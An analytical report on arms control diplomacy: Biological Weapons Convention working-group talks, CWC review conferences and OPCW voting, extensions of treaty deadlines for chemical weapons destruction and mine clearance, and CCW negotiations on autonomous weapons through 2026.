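Delegates also disagreed in February about how long the mechanisms should last. One proposal would have each review conference decide whether to renew them, and another would have them continue until a review conference ended them. Because these decisions require consensus, any one state could end the mechanisms under the first proposal by blocking renewal, or preserve them under the second by blocking termination.

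### The last session

The Working Group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days left to settle the text. In a video message reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the treaty still has no permanent science body, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance. He warned that AI and biotechnology are making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain.

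The parties' annual meeting, planned for 14 to 16 December, is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. If the group agrees on a report, the conference can consider it. Meyer has suggested drafting some measures so that the conference can put them into effect immediately. Otherwise the parties might only start another process in 2027 and have to wait until the following review, in 2032, for anything to change.

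Bencini warned in August that the whole process could collapse without agreement. He said the parties would then be back where they were in 2021, because they would not repeat the last four years of work. Guthrie reports that some individual delegates were already wondering about other forums (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026). One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could be a basis for investigating alleged attacks. It has no equivalent of Article X, so the argument over balancing science advice with cooperation would not arise.

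### Did the meetings keep the treaty alive or replace decisions?

The case for the meetings is strongest for the years just after 2001. The United States refused to negotiate a verification protocol and many other governments refused to give up on one, so a meeting with the power to make decisions would have had nothing to decide. Without the meetings, officials would probably not have met for five years, and a failed review in 2006 could then have seriously damaged the treaty. Instead, they kept meeting, the support unit gave the treaty a small staff, and membership grew from fewer than 150 states in 2001 to 189 in 2025. Guthrie also credits the treaty with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared, though this success owes more to the ban itself than to the meetings.

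The charge that meetings replaced decisions fits the later record better. By 2016 most parties wanted to do more, but they got another round of discussion. The 2018–2020 programme ended without agreed results, and the 2022 review passed its main questions to a group that missed its preferred deadline. The annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 could not hold substantive discussions. Delay also does harm because diplomats move on. In February 2026, Guthrie noticed that perhaps only a handful of those in the room had attended the briefings on science advice held before the 2022 review, and that the lack of experience showed in some of the speeches.

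Giving the annual meetings more power would help, but perhaps less than supporters hope. Under consensus, Iran or Russia could block a decision every December as easily as every five years. But governments can change their positions between reviews, and they could retry a failed decision sooner. The 2017 meeting shows that this can matter. The change would make the most difference for practical tasks, such as replacing an expert or starting a study of a new technique, because few governments have much reason to object to them and a five-year wait could make the work useless.

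## Chemical Weapons Convention reviews and the change in the OPCW's work

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annual meeting that can take decisions, which many delegates to the biological talks want for their own treaty. This meeting, the Conference of the States Parties, directs the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors, laboratory and budget. A 41-member Executive Council supervises the organisation between sessions. The treaty's review conferences are special sessions of the same Conference.

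### Three agreed reports and two failures

| Review | Outcome document | Main content, or reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Political declaration and report | Calls for wider membership and better national laws, which led to action plans on both that October |
| 2008 | Report | Reaffirmed the duty to destroy stockpiles on time; further work on inspections and national laws |
| 2013 | Political declaration and report | Concern about possible chemical attacks in Syria; guidelines on attendance by non-governmental organisations |
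| 2018 | None | Syria, and a new power to identify attackers |
| 2023 | None | The same dispute |

At the April 2013 review, the parties could still agree on wording about Syria. Reports of chemical attacks in its civil war had only begun to appear, and Syria could not block a text because it had not yet joined the treaty. The parties expressed concern about the possible use of chemical weapons there but blamed nobody, and Syria's ally Russia accepted the wording.

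Syria joined that September, after a much larger attack near Damascus. OPCW investigators later concluded that government forces had used chemical weapons in several cases. Western governments insisted that any review document mention this, and Syria and Russia refused to accept one that did. The November 2018 review failed over this dispute, and its chair, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, could only issue a summary on his own authority.

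### The week of the 2023 review

Governments prepared for the fifth review through a working group that met 22 times over ten months and produced a draft with broad support on most subjects, according to Jakob's chapter *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* in SIPRI's 2024 yearbook. But the parties had allowed only five working days for the conference, fewer than for any earlier review.

CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023) reports that some governments had considered adopting a final document by vote. The rules allowed this, because a review conference has the same voting powers as an annual one. Others thought a vote would be too politically damaging, and earlier reviews had always decided substantive matters by consensus.

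The conference opened in The Hague on Monday 15 May under the Dutch ambassador Henk Cor van der Kwast. Delegates argued first about which non-governmental organisations could attend. They then held a secret ballot because Lithuania, North Macedonia and Russia were competing for Eastern Europe's two vice-chair posts. Lithuania won 91 votes, North Macedonia 86 and Russia 45.

On Tuesday, van der Kwast appointed four diplomats to work on the hardest subjects while the opening speeches continued. Many governments called on Syria to cooperate with investigators. Syria replied that it had met all its obligations and that the team identifying attackers was illegal.

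Delegates held most of Wednesday's talks behind closed doors, and by Thursday morning they had made progress on industry inspections, staffing, counterterrorism and civil society. The main committee's Mexican chair, José Antonio Zabalgoitia, was "reasonably optimistic" about some of the key paragraphs on the threat of chemical weapons, including the language on Syria.

That optimism ended after lunch, when Zabalgoitia reported that fundamental differences remained. Van der Kwast announced that the conference would adopt only a factual report. The sudden end surprised delegates, some of whom walked around the room wondering whether anyone could rescue the talks.

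On Friday, Ecuador read a statement for 57 states on the importance of investigating chemical attacks in Syria. France spoke for more than 70 states that regretted the lack of a consensus document. Russia led a third statement on behalf of eleven states, including China, Iran and Syria. The State of Palestine joined both the French and the Russian statements, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023).

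Supporters of strong language on Syria could probably have won a vote. Of the 57 states that backed Ecuador's statement, 55 were at the conference, enough for a two-thirds majority if no more than 27 states voted against them. But a document adopted over Russian objections would have added little, because the annual Conference could take any specific decision later. Some delegations said they were glad nobody had forced a vote.

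Rozei (2023) reports in *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* that Van der Kwast blamed the failure on a lack of time. Some delegates also thought he should have used the remaining hours. But Albalawi and Burck (2023) point out in *The Pursuit of Consensus* that the latest nuclear and biological reviews lasted three or four weeks and did not reach consensus either. Guthrie, who also reported on the conference, defended ending it early because more argument could have hardened positions and endangered what delegates had already agreed.

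### How the annual Conference changed the treaty's work

Under the treaty, the annual Conference can decide by a two-thirds vote if a 24-hour delay fails to produce consensus. Abstentions do not count, so a decision can pass with the support of fewer than half the treaty's members. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members, so an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against.

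| Decision | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying those responsible for chemical attacks | June 2018 | 82 for, 24 against |
| Adding nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals | November 2019 | Consensus |
| Suspending some of Syria's rights | April 2021 | 87 for, 15 against, 34 abstentions |
| Ruling out aerosols of certain drugs for policing | December 2021 | 85 for, 10 against, 33 abstentions |

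A joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW identified who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until November 2017, when a Russian veto ended its mandate. After that, OPCW investigators could establish that an attack had taken place but not who had carried it out. Britain and its allies therefore called a special session of the Conference, where no state has a veto, and in 2018 the Conference gave the OPCW the power to identify perpetrators. Russia argued that only the Security Council had this power.

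The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do the work. By May 2023, the team had published three reports on five cases, and in each it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that Syrian government forces were responsible.

In 2019, the parties made their first change to the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. A year earlier, attackers in the English city of Salisbury had used a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The treaty already banned novichoks as weapons but did not list them, so parties had no specific duty to declare them. Russia and a group of Western states each proposed additions, and the Conference accepted chemicals from the novichok and carbamate families by consensus. The change took effect for every party in June 2020, without ratification.

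In 2021 the Conference decided that spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl, was inconsistent with law enforcement under the treaty. The treaty allows some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments had disagreed about whether this was one of them. Russian forces had used an aerosol of this type to end the 2002 Moscow theatre siege, in which more than 120 hostages died.

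Quinn's *OPCW*, a summary of the 2021 session, reports that South Korea's delegate described the decision as identifying a common understanding without creating new obligations. Voting weakens such a decision, because it is hard to call it an agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning when ten of them voted against it. By contrast, the 2019 additions have clear legal force because they changed the treaty's lists.

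### From destruction to prevention

In July 2023, less than two months after the failed review, the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles, many years after the treaty's original deadline. Overseeing this destruction had been the OPCW's main task since 1997. Fernando Arias, then its director-general, told the Executive Council that the organisation now had to concentrate on existing and new threats (OPCW (2023)).

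Much of the prevention work is inspecting chemical plants to check that companies are not making weapons or diverting chemicals for use in them. The OPCW's annual target is 241 inspections, but it cut the number during the pandemic. It planned 200 for 2025 and 210 for 2026, and expects to return to the full target in 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

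The treaty bans the use of riot control agents as a method of warfare. Governments must declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, but inspectors do not routinely check the stocks. This matters in Ukraine, where the OPCW confirmed in three reports between November 2024 and June 2025 that samples from the front line contained CS, a riot control agent. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical, so the organisation did not report who had used it. The OPCW cannot open a wider investigation on its own initiative.

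The organisation has also expanded its technical capacity. Its Centre for Chemistry and Technology (the ChemTech Centre) opened in May 2023, three days before the review conference. Governments, the European Union, chemical associations and individuals contributed €34.6 million towards it. The centre replaced an older laboratory and equipment store, and the OPCW uses it to analyse chemicals, conduct research, and train inspectors and emergency crews.

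In December 2024, Arias set up a temporary working group on AI under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The group studied the risks of AI in chemistry and how inspectors could use it. It produced two reports within a year, with a final one due in early 2026. The Conference and the Executive Council now discuss emerging technologies at every regular session. The 2026–2027 budget also included a proposed post for AI and data science. None of this required an agreed review document, although in a report for the 2023 review, scientists had recommended closer monitoring of AI.

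### Syria after Assad

Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government on 8 December 2024. The OPCW had long reported that Assad's declaration of chemical weapons was incomplete, but his government had obstructed its work. The Investigation and Identification Team entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, when one of its members accompanied Arias to Damascus.

In 2025, OPCW teams visited 19 sites in Syria, 15 of which Assad's government had never declared. They found enough evidence to consider that at least two undeclared locations should have been declared. In October, the Executive Council authorised the rapid destruction of any weapons too dangerous to move, provided OPCW staff verified the result and preserved evidence of past attacks.

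A lack of money and conflict in the region have slowed the work. Syria's new government cannot pay for it, and the OPCW relies on voluntary contributions for most of its own costs in Syria, which its regular budget does not cover. Late payments by member states forced the OPCW to use up its entire reserve fund in October 2025. A United Nations official says in Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) that the conflict had put further site visits on hold, though interviews and document reviews continued.

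The change of government also reopened the April 2021 decision to suspend some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, including its right to vote. Under that decision, Syria would regain these rights once the director-general reported that it had completed a list of measures. In November 2025, Arias said Syria had not yet completed them but acknowledged that the Conference could decide how to proceed. The Conference then adopted without a vote a decision on restoring Syria's rights, although Brazil dissociated itself from it. Arias understood the decision to leave the matter to the Executive Council.

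The OPCW Executive Council restored Syria's rights and privileges on 9 July 2026 by adopting a proposal that 66 states had sponsored, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Foreign Ministry, 2026). The Council acted by consensus, and no OPCW proposal had ever had more sponsors, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026).

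### Does the power to vote make failed reviews less costly?

Events after the 2023 review are good evidence that a standing body limits the damage from a failed review. Delegates at the review had made progress on how long employees could stay at the OPCW and how to recruit from more regions. In November, the annual Conference adopted decisions on both. Without an annual meeting, governments might have waited five years to try again.

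Regular meetings probably mattered more than voting in those two cases, because the review had already brought governments close to agreement. Voting was decisive on Syria, because Russia and its allies could have blocked the 2018 decision under consensus, and the OPCW would then have had no team to identify attackers. But the majority could not make Assad's government cooperate. Arias reported in late 2021 that Syria had completed none of the measures required of it, and the breakthrough came only when Assad fell.

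NPT review conferences have a voting rule but never use it, so having such a rule is not enough. The OPCW has to pay staff and plan inspections, so its members must adopt a budget even when they disagree. An NPT review conference can end without a document, and no one's pay is affected. The nuclear powers might also resist being outvoted on their own arsenals more strongly than Russia resisted being outvoted on Syria's.

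The main objection to voting is that it divides the members. Several governments abstained from all four roll-call votes at the 2021 session because there was no consensus. Pakistan's ambassador warned of "politicization and hollow grandstanding". The UAE Mission to the UN defended consensus again after the annual Conference adopted another decision on Syria in 2023.

The 2018 vote led to further disputes. Opponents of the Investigation and Identification Team voted against budgets that paid for it, and the 2022–2023 budget passed by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. The vote also made it harder for states to agree at review conferences, because Russia and Syria rejected any mention of the team's work. The power to vote may therefore have made failed reviews more likely as well as less damaging.

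Russia has lost influence too. In November 2025, it failed for the third time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, as Ukraine's foreign minister pointed out in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*. A government that keeps losing votes and elections has less reason to support an organisation or accept its findings.

But the membership was already divided before the 2018 vote, as the Russian veto of 2017 shows, and no state has left the treaty since. The parties have also found ways to reach consensus again. The budget for 2026–2027 was the first since 2018 to pass without a vote, according to Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW (2025). Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. At the same session, China, Iran and Russia did the same with the OPCW's annual report. Opponents may be more willing to let a decision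 pass this way when they know they would lose a vote.

The sixth review is due in 2028. About a year and a half before the fifth, the annual Conference recommended a working group to prepare for it, and the Executive Council set one up the following spring (OPCW's *Report of the Chairperson of the Working Group* (2023)). On the same timetable, a group would start work in 2027. In the meantime, the annual Conference has an agenda item on following up earlier reviews, but OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) lists only van der Kwast's reflections from June 2023 under it.

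Assad's government, one of the two main objectors in 2023, has fallen, and Syria's new government has less reason to block a text on past attacks. Russia still rejects the work of the Investigation and Identification Team, and the parties now also have to decide what to say about chemical weapons in Ukraine.

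## Missed deadlines and extension requests in disarmament treaties

The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons sixteen years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's original deadline. It still had to destroy them because the convention is permanent, whereas the limits in a treaty with an end date, such as New START, lapse when the treaty expires. A state that misses a deadline in a permanent treaty is in breach until it meets the obligation, and the other parties have to determine whether anyone may grant it more time, and on what terms.

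### Chemical weapons and the limit of 2012

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states until 29 April 2007, ten years after it entered into force, to destroy their stockpiles. SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011) gives the interim targets as 20% after five years and 45% after seven. A state that expected to miss the final deadline had until April 2006 to request an extension. The annual Conference would decide each request after the Executive Council made a recommendation, but it could not extend any deadline beyond 29 April 2012.

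States had destroyed only about a quarter of their declared chemical weapons stocks by the April 2007 deadline. The previous December, the Conference had extended the deadline to the end of 2008 for South Korea, April 2009 for India and the end of 2010 for Libya. It gave Russia and the United States the maximum extension. South Korea and India met their new deadlines. Albania, which had only sixteen tons, told the Council two days before the 2007 deadline that it would be late. It never requested an extension and finished that July.

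*The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) notes that the United States warned in its April 2006 extension request that it did not expect to meet the 2012 deadline either. The Conference approved that deadline despite the warning.

By the end of 2011, the United States had destroyed 90% of its most dangerous category of chemical weapons, Russia 60% and Libya 54%. Libya's deadline had also moved to April 2012, but a broken heating unit, sanctions and a civil war had interrupted its work. All three states were going to miss their deadlines, and nobody could grant them another extension. The Executive Council did not consider it viable to suspend their rights, a step the Conference later took against Syria.

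The Conference fell back on its general powers to oversee the treaty. Its decision of 1 December 2011, OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), confirmed that further extensions "are not possible" and that destruction had to continue in "the shortest time possible". It set no new deadline but required each late state to name its own completion date and to accept closer supervision:

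- a detailed plan listing the types and approximate quantities of weapons to be destroyed each year, and the facilities involved
- a progress report and a closed briefing at every regular session of the Executive Council, and again at each annual Conference
- separate reports by the OPCW's director-general, based on what inspectors had found
- visits by the director-general and a Council delegation, alternating each year between Russia and the United States, with Libya visited every two years

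The states that missed the deadline also had to keep paying for destruction and its verification. The annual Conference would review their progress at a special meeting, and each review conference would examine the whole arrangement.

The decision avoided declaring a breach of the treaty and attributed the delays to reasons unrelated to the three states' commitment. Iran objected that the Conference should recognise non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a very limited period for finishing. Iran had a good legal case, because the treaty allowed no date after April 2012. But according to CBW Events, most governments blamed technical and economic problems rather than unwillingness to disarm, and they had little reason to punish states that were still destroying weapons under inspection.

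Russia planned to finish in December 2015 and did so in 2017. The United States planned to finish in September 2023 and did so that July, after spending more than eleven years on the last tenth of its stockpile. It met its date partly because it had chosen such a distant one. It is hard to know whether the reports and visits sped up either programme, but they let other governments see that the delay was not a cover for keeping the weapons.

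### How the mine treaty grants more time

The Mine Ban Convention gives parties four years to destroy their stockpiles, with no procedure for an extension, and ten years to clear mined land. A party can request more than one extension of the clearance deadline, each for up to ten years.

A government requesting an extension must state how much time it wants and explain in detail why. The explanation must cover the state of its clearance programme and the money and equipment available. The parties set up the rest of the process between 2006 and 2008. A committee of four states analyses each request, puts questions to the government and consults expert organisations such as the HALO Trust, a mine clearance charity. All the parties then decide on the request at their annual meeting or at a review conference.

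The process depends on requests arriving by 31 March, about nine months before the annual meeting. The Committee on Article 5 Implementation's *Activities and Priorities for Implementation* (2025) shows that only five of the fourteen requests the parties considered in December 2025 had arrived by that date, and one of those was incomplete. The committee complained that it had finished some analyses too late for governments to prepare their decisions properly.

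When the parties were designing the process for requesting extensions, an Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2006) paper stated that extensions were "not an automatic right". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL, 2010) reported that 22 states had requested one by November 2010, three of them for the second time. Fourteen states applied in 2025, including Cambodia, which requested its third extension.

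The parties appear never to have refused a request outright. They probably came closest with Senegal, which had a deadline of 1 March 2026 but did not ask for three more years until November 2025, too late for the committee to analyse the request. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Decisions on the request submitted by Senegal for an extended deadline* (2025), a draft from the last days of the meeting, granted Senegal one year and required it to submit a detailed request by the following March.

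Cambodia's request was awkward because Thailand chaired the committee and had accused Cambodia in July 2025 of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Another committee member presented the analysis of the request, presumably to avoid a conflict of interest. The parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention unanimously gave Cambodia until the end of 2030 and stressed that it would need to work with Thailand to survey and clear the land.

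### Angola's record

Angola's original mine clearance deadline was in 2013. The parties moved it to 2018 and then to the end of 2025, and in March 2025 Angola asked for another five years. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives enough detail to check whether five years is realistic.

| Angola's mined land | Square kilometres |
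|---|---|
| Cleared in 2024 | 3.0 |
| Released in 2024 after surveys, without full clearance | 2.5 |
| Still to be dealt with, in 965 areas | 57.1 |

At the 2024 rate of about 5.5 square kilometres a year, releasing the remaining land would take Angola a little over ten years, until about 2035. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to release about 9.5 square kilometres a year from 2025 onwards, roughly 70% more than in 2024. Surveys might speed this up by showing that some of the land has no mines. But Angola reported a lack of funding, missing records of where mines were laid, and mines with so little metal that they are hard to detect, so a fourth extension request seems likely.

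Extensions sometimes succeed. Croatia, which had received two, announced on 27 February 2026 that it had finished, two days before its deadline. According to *Božinović* (Grandov, 2026), it had spent more than €1.2 billion and destroyed more than 63,000 mines. The parties recognised its completion at their meeting in Geneva on 30 November.

At their 2014 review conference, the parties set a goal of completing all mine clearance by 2025, but Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts only five states that have finished since then. Of the 32 states it lists with current deadlines, 26 had been working towards completion for at least 20 years. One of its researchers told UN News (2025) that 2030 seems to have replaced 2025 as the target.

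### Shorter extensions for cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also gives parties ten years to clear contaminated land, but it limits each extension to five years. Unlike the mine treaty, it allows extensions for destroying stockpiles. With shorter extensions, governments have to explain their delays more often and can less easily put off the difficult work for a decade.

Deadline extensions under the Convention on Cluster Munitions have not led states to finish clearance on time. Before the treaty's third review conference in September 2026, the project Mine Action Review judged that no party was on track to finish by then. It thought nine could finish by 2031 if they had enough money (Mines Advisory Group, *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions*, 2026). Funding probably matters more than the length of an extension.

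### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Convention, the first states to do so. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Even with Lebanon joining, membership fell from 166 to 162. Lithuania had also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025.

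The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* (2025) reports that the five states cited the military threat from Russia for these decisions. Deadlines played no visible part. None of the five was among the 34 states still clearing mines in late 2025, and none was late in destroying its stockpile. They wanted to be able to use mines again, which a deadline extension would not have allowed.

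Ukraine had no quick legal exit because the treaty does not release a state in the middle of a war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, another clearance organisation, reports that the other parties concluded that December that the treaty does not permit this. Ukraine had already been in breach of its deadline for destroying its stockpile for fifteen years, but it tried to set the treaty aside because of the war.

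### Do extensions help or weaken a treaty?

Supporters of extensions point out that some states cannot meet their deadlines, however hard they try. Calling them violators would not get any land cleared, and could discourage them from reporting honestly or drive them out of the treaty. An extension keeps them in compliance and requires them to publish a plan that donors and campaigners can check. More than half of the affected parties reduced their contamination in 2024, and many are therefore still making progress under extended deadlines.

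No state with clearance left to do has withdrawn from the Mine Ban Convention. This is consistent with the argument that extensions keep states in the convention but does not prove it, because such a state has little to gain by leaving. It would still have the mines and might lose foreign help in removing them. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile, could not get an extension and has been in breach ever since, yet it has not withdrawn. Extensions may therefore matter less for keeping states in the treaty than their supporters assume.

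Campaigners complain that governments have come to rely on extensions. ICBL's *Clear mines* points out that extensions were meant for exceptional cases, such as continuing conflict or very heavy contamination, and argues that several would have been unnecessary if work had started earlier or been more efficient. If a government expects approval, it can spend its money elsewhere and apply again later.

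Some requests look like formalities. In 2025 Argentina asked for three more years to clear areas it says it has no effective control over, and it was the only one of that year's first thirteen applicants to offer no multi-year work plan. The parties also struggle to enforce the conditions they attach to extensions. Six states were due to submit updated plans in 2025 under earlier extensions, but by late November only Bosnia and Herzegovina and Ukraine had done so.

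By 2025, 94 parties had finished destroying their stockpiles, and only Greece and Ukraine were late. A government knows where its stockpile is and can destroy it in a few places, while mined land may be spread across a country, badly recorded or in the middle of a war. This could explain most of the difference in results between stockpile destruction and mine clearance, so the stockpile record doesn't necessarily show that a firm deadline works better.

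Refusing more requests would probably achieve little, since a refused state would still have the same mines and the same budget. The parties have more to gain from granting shorter extensions when a plan is weak, as they did with Senegal, and from following up on the plans they have already approved. The states that were late in destroying their chemical weapons were supervised much more closely than most mine-affected states are, even though they received no extension. They could also afford most of the work or attract foreign money for it. Many mine-affected states can do neither, and the committee in Geneva that examines their clearance plans has no money to fund better ones. In 2025 the United States, one of the largest donors, froze its funding for mine clearance.

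## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and autonomous weapons

Governments negotiated the mine and cluster munitions bans as separate treaties because they could not get them adopted under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules for particular weapons are in five protocols, of which each state must choose at least two.

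Under Article 8, delegates at a CCW review conference can adopt a new protocol or amend the treaty. The new text binds only the states that accept it, but adopting it requires consensus.

### New law in the 1990s and 2001

The CCW did not originally require regular reviews. Any party could request one after ten years without a conference, and France did so in 1993. At the first review, in Vienna in 1995, delegates adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies gave up little, because hardly any had such weapons and the protocol did not cover the lasers they already used to measure distances and guide bombs.

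The delegates could not agree on mines in Vienna and needed two more sessions in Geneva before they adopted a revised mine protocol in May 1996. It required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and most of those scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. States could put off some of the technical requirements for nine years. The protocol also applied in civil wars.

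The second review conference, in December 2001, extended the rest of the convention to civil wars. The United States had proposed this change, and in the same month it halted the biological weapons review. Both conferences worked by consensus, and their outcomes differed because the United States wanted different things from them.

The 2001 review also set up an expert group on unexploded shells and bombs. A year later the parties told it to negotiate an "instrument", and their annual meeting in November 2003 adopted the result as the fifth protocol. They have not adopted another protocol since, as Magnus Løvold points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold reports on the CCW from Geneva and plainly favours a treaty on autonomous weapons.

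### Taking mines and cluster munitions elsewhere

The 1996 mine protocol disappointed the governments that wanted a complete ban. That October, Canada invited them to negotiate one themselves and sign it by the end of 1997. They finished the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. Norway used the same method after the CCW's 2006 review conference refused to open negotiations on banning cluster munitions, and more than 100 states adopted that ban in Dublin in 2008.

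The Mine Ban Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions are both much stronger than anything the CCW had produced. The mine ban makes no exception for detectable or short-lived mines, the cluster munitions ban makes very few exceptions, and both require states to destroy their stockpiles.

The Mine Ban Convention has 162 parties even after the recent withdrawals, while the CCW has 128. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which all accepted the CCW's 1996 mine protocol, have stayed out of the ban. They have also stayed out of the cluster munitions ban, which has only about 110 parties. Their absence has mattered most in Ukraine, where Russia has used both types of weapon and the United States has supplied both to the Ukrainian side.

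The separate 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions also made a weaker agreement inside the CCW harder to reach. At the 2011 review, the United States and other military powers backed a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states delay further restrictions for up to twelve years. They argued that it would cover most of the world's stocks, whose owners had not joined the 2008 treaty. Fifty states, most of which had joined or signed that treaty, objected that the protocol would legitimise newer weapons they had just outlawed, and the negotiations collapsed.

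In this case, supporters of a ban used the consensus requirement to block a weaker rule. They had good reason to protect the ban, but the largest arsenals remained without any specific limits.

### The expert group on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Parties to the convention began informal talks about these weapons in 2014 and later set up an expert group open to all parties. The group's mandate has changed slowly.

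| Year | Meeting | Task of the expert group |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fifth review | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations |
| 2021 | Sixth review | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Annual meeting | Formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | Seventh review | Elaborate an instrument, with its legal status left open |

The expert group first met in 2017, and by 2019 the parties had endorsed eleven guiding principles. At the 2021 review, several governments wanted to go further. In a joint statement with states including Norway, South Africa and Sweden, Switzerland (2021) said it was deeply disappointing how that year's expert talks had ended, because the group had failed to build on real progress.

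The 2023 mandate was the group's first to run for three years, according to the Netherlands, which chaired the group. The parties asked the group to report to the 2026 review conference, and preferably to finish its work before the end of 2025.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December version, describes an autonomous weapon as an integrated system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Its central safeguard is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase loose enough to cover both a soldier approving each strike and a commander setting limits hours beforehand. As in the biological weapons talks, delegates accepted each passage only provisionally until they had agreed on the whole.

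The group adopted its elements by consensus in early September 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian representatives had first deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

### How many states want a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty cite several country totals, which measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number was over 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. According to Løvold, 130 countries have at some point signalled support for a new treaty.

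The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. In October 2026, 163 countries voted in its disarmament committee for a text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". This was the largest vote in favour of any of these texts, but the text also made the weakest commitment, because an instrument need not be binding. The opposition has changed more than the support. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against such a resolution, and by 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them.

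The General Assembly cannot instruct the CCW to negotiate, but it can open its own negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The resolutions therefore also show how much support such negotiations might have.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties had trouble finding someone to preside over the 2026 review. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* called this unsurprising, since some states had used procedural arguments to prevent debate at earlier meetings. The post eventually went to the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni.

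Two proposals for a negotiating mandate were ready beforehand. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over whether observers could speak. Russia blocked the agenda. Its main target was the European Union, which is not a party to the CCW. Much of the later bargaining happened in private.

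A clear majority backed Schialer's approach early in the week. The table shows what happened to the wording afterwards, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with all the operative parts in square brackets and weaker alternatives beside them |
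| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2.00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties agreed on the last version, under which the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

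Russia objected most strongly. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and it also rejected the references to prohibitions and restrictions. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons, while the United States wanted voluntary norms. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the United States would have gone alone, because Russia's refusal meant that it did not have to block the later drafts.

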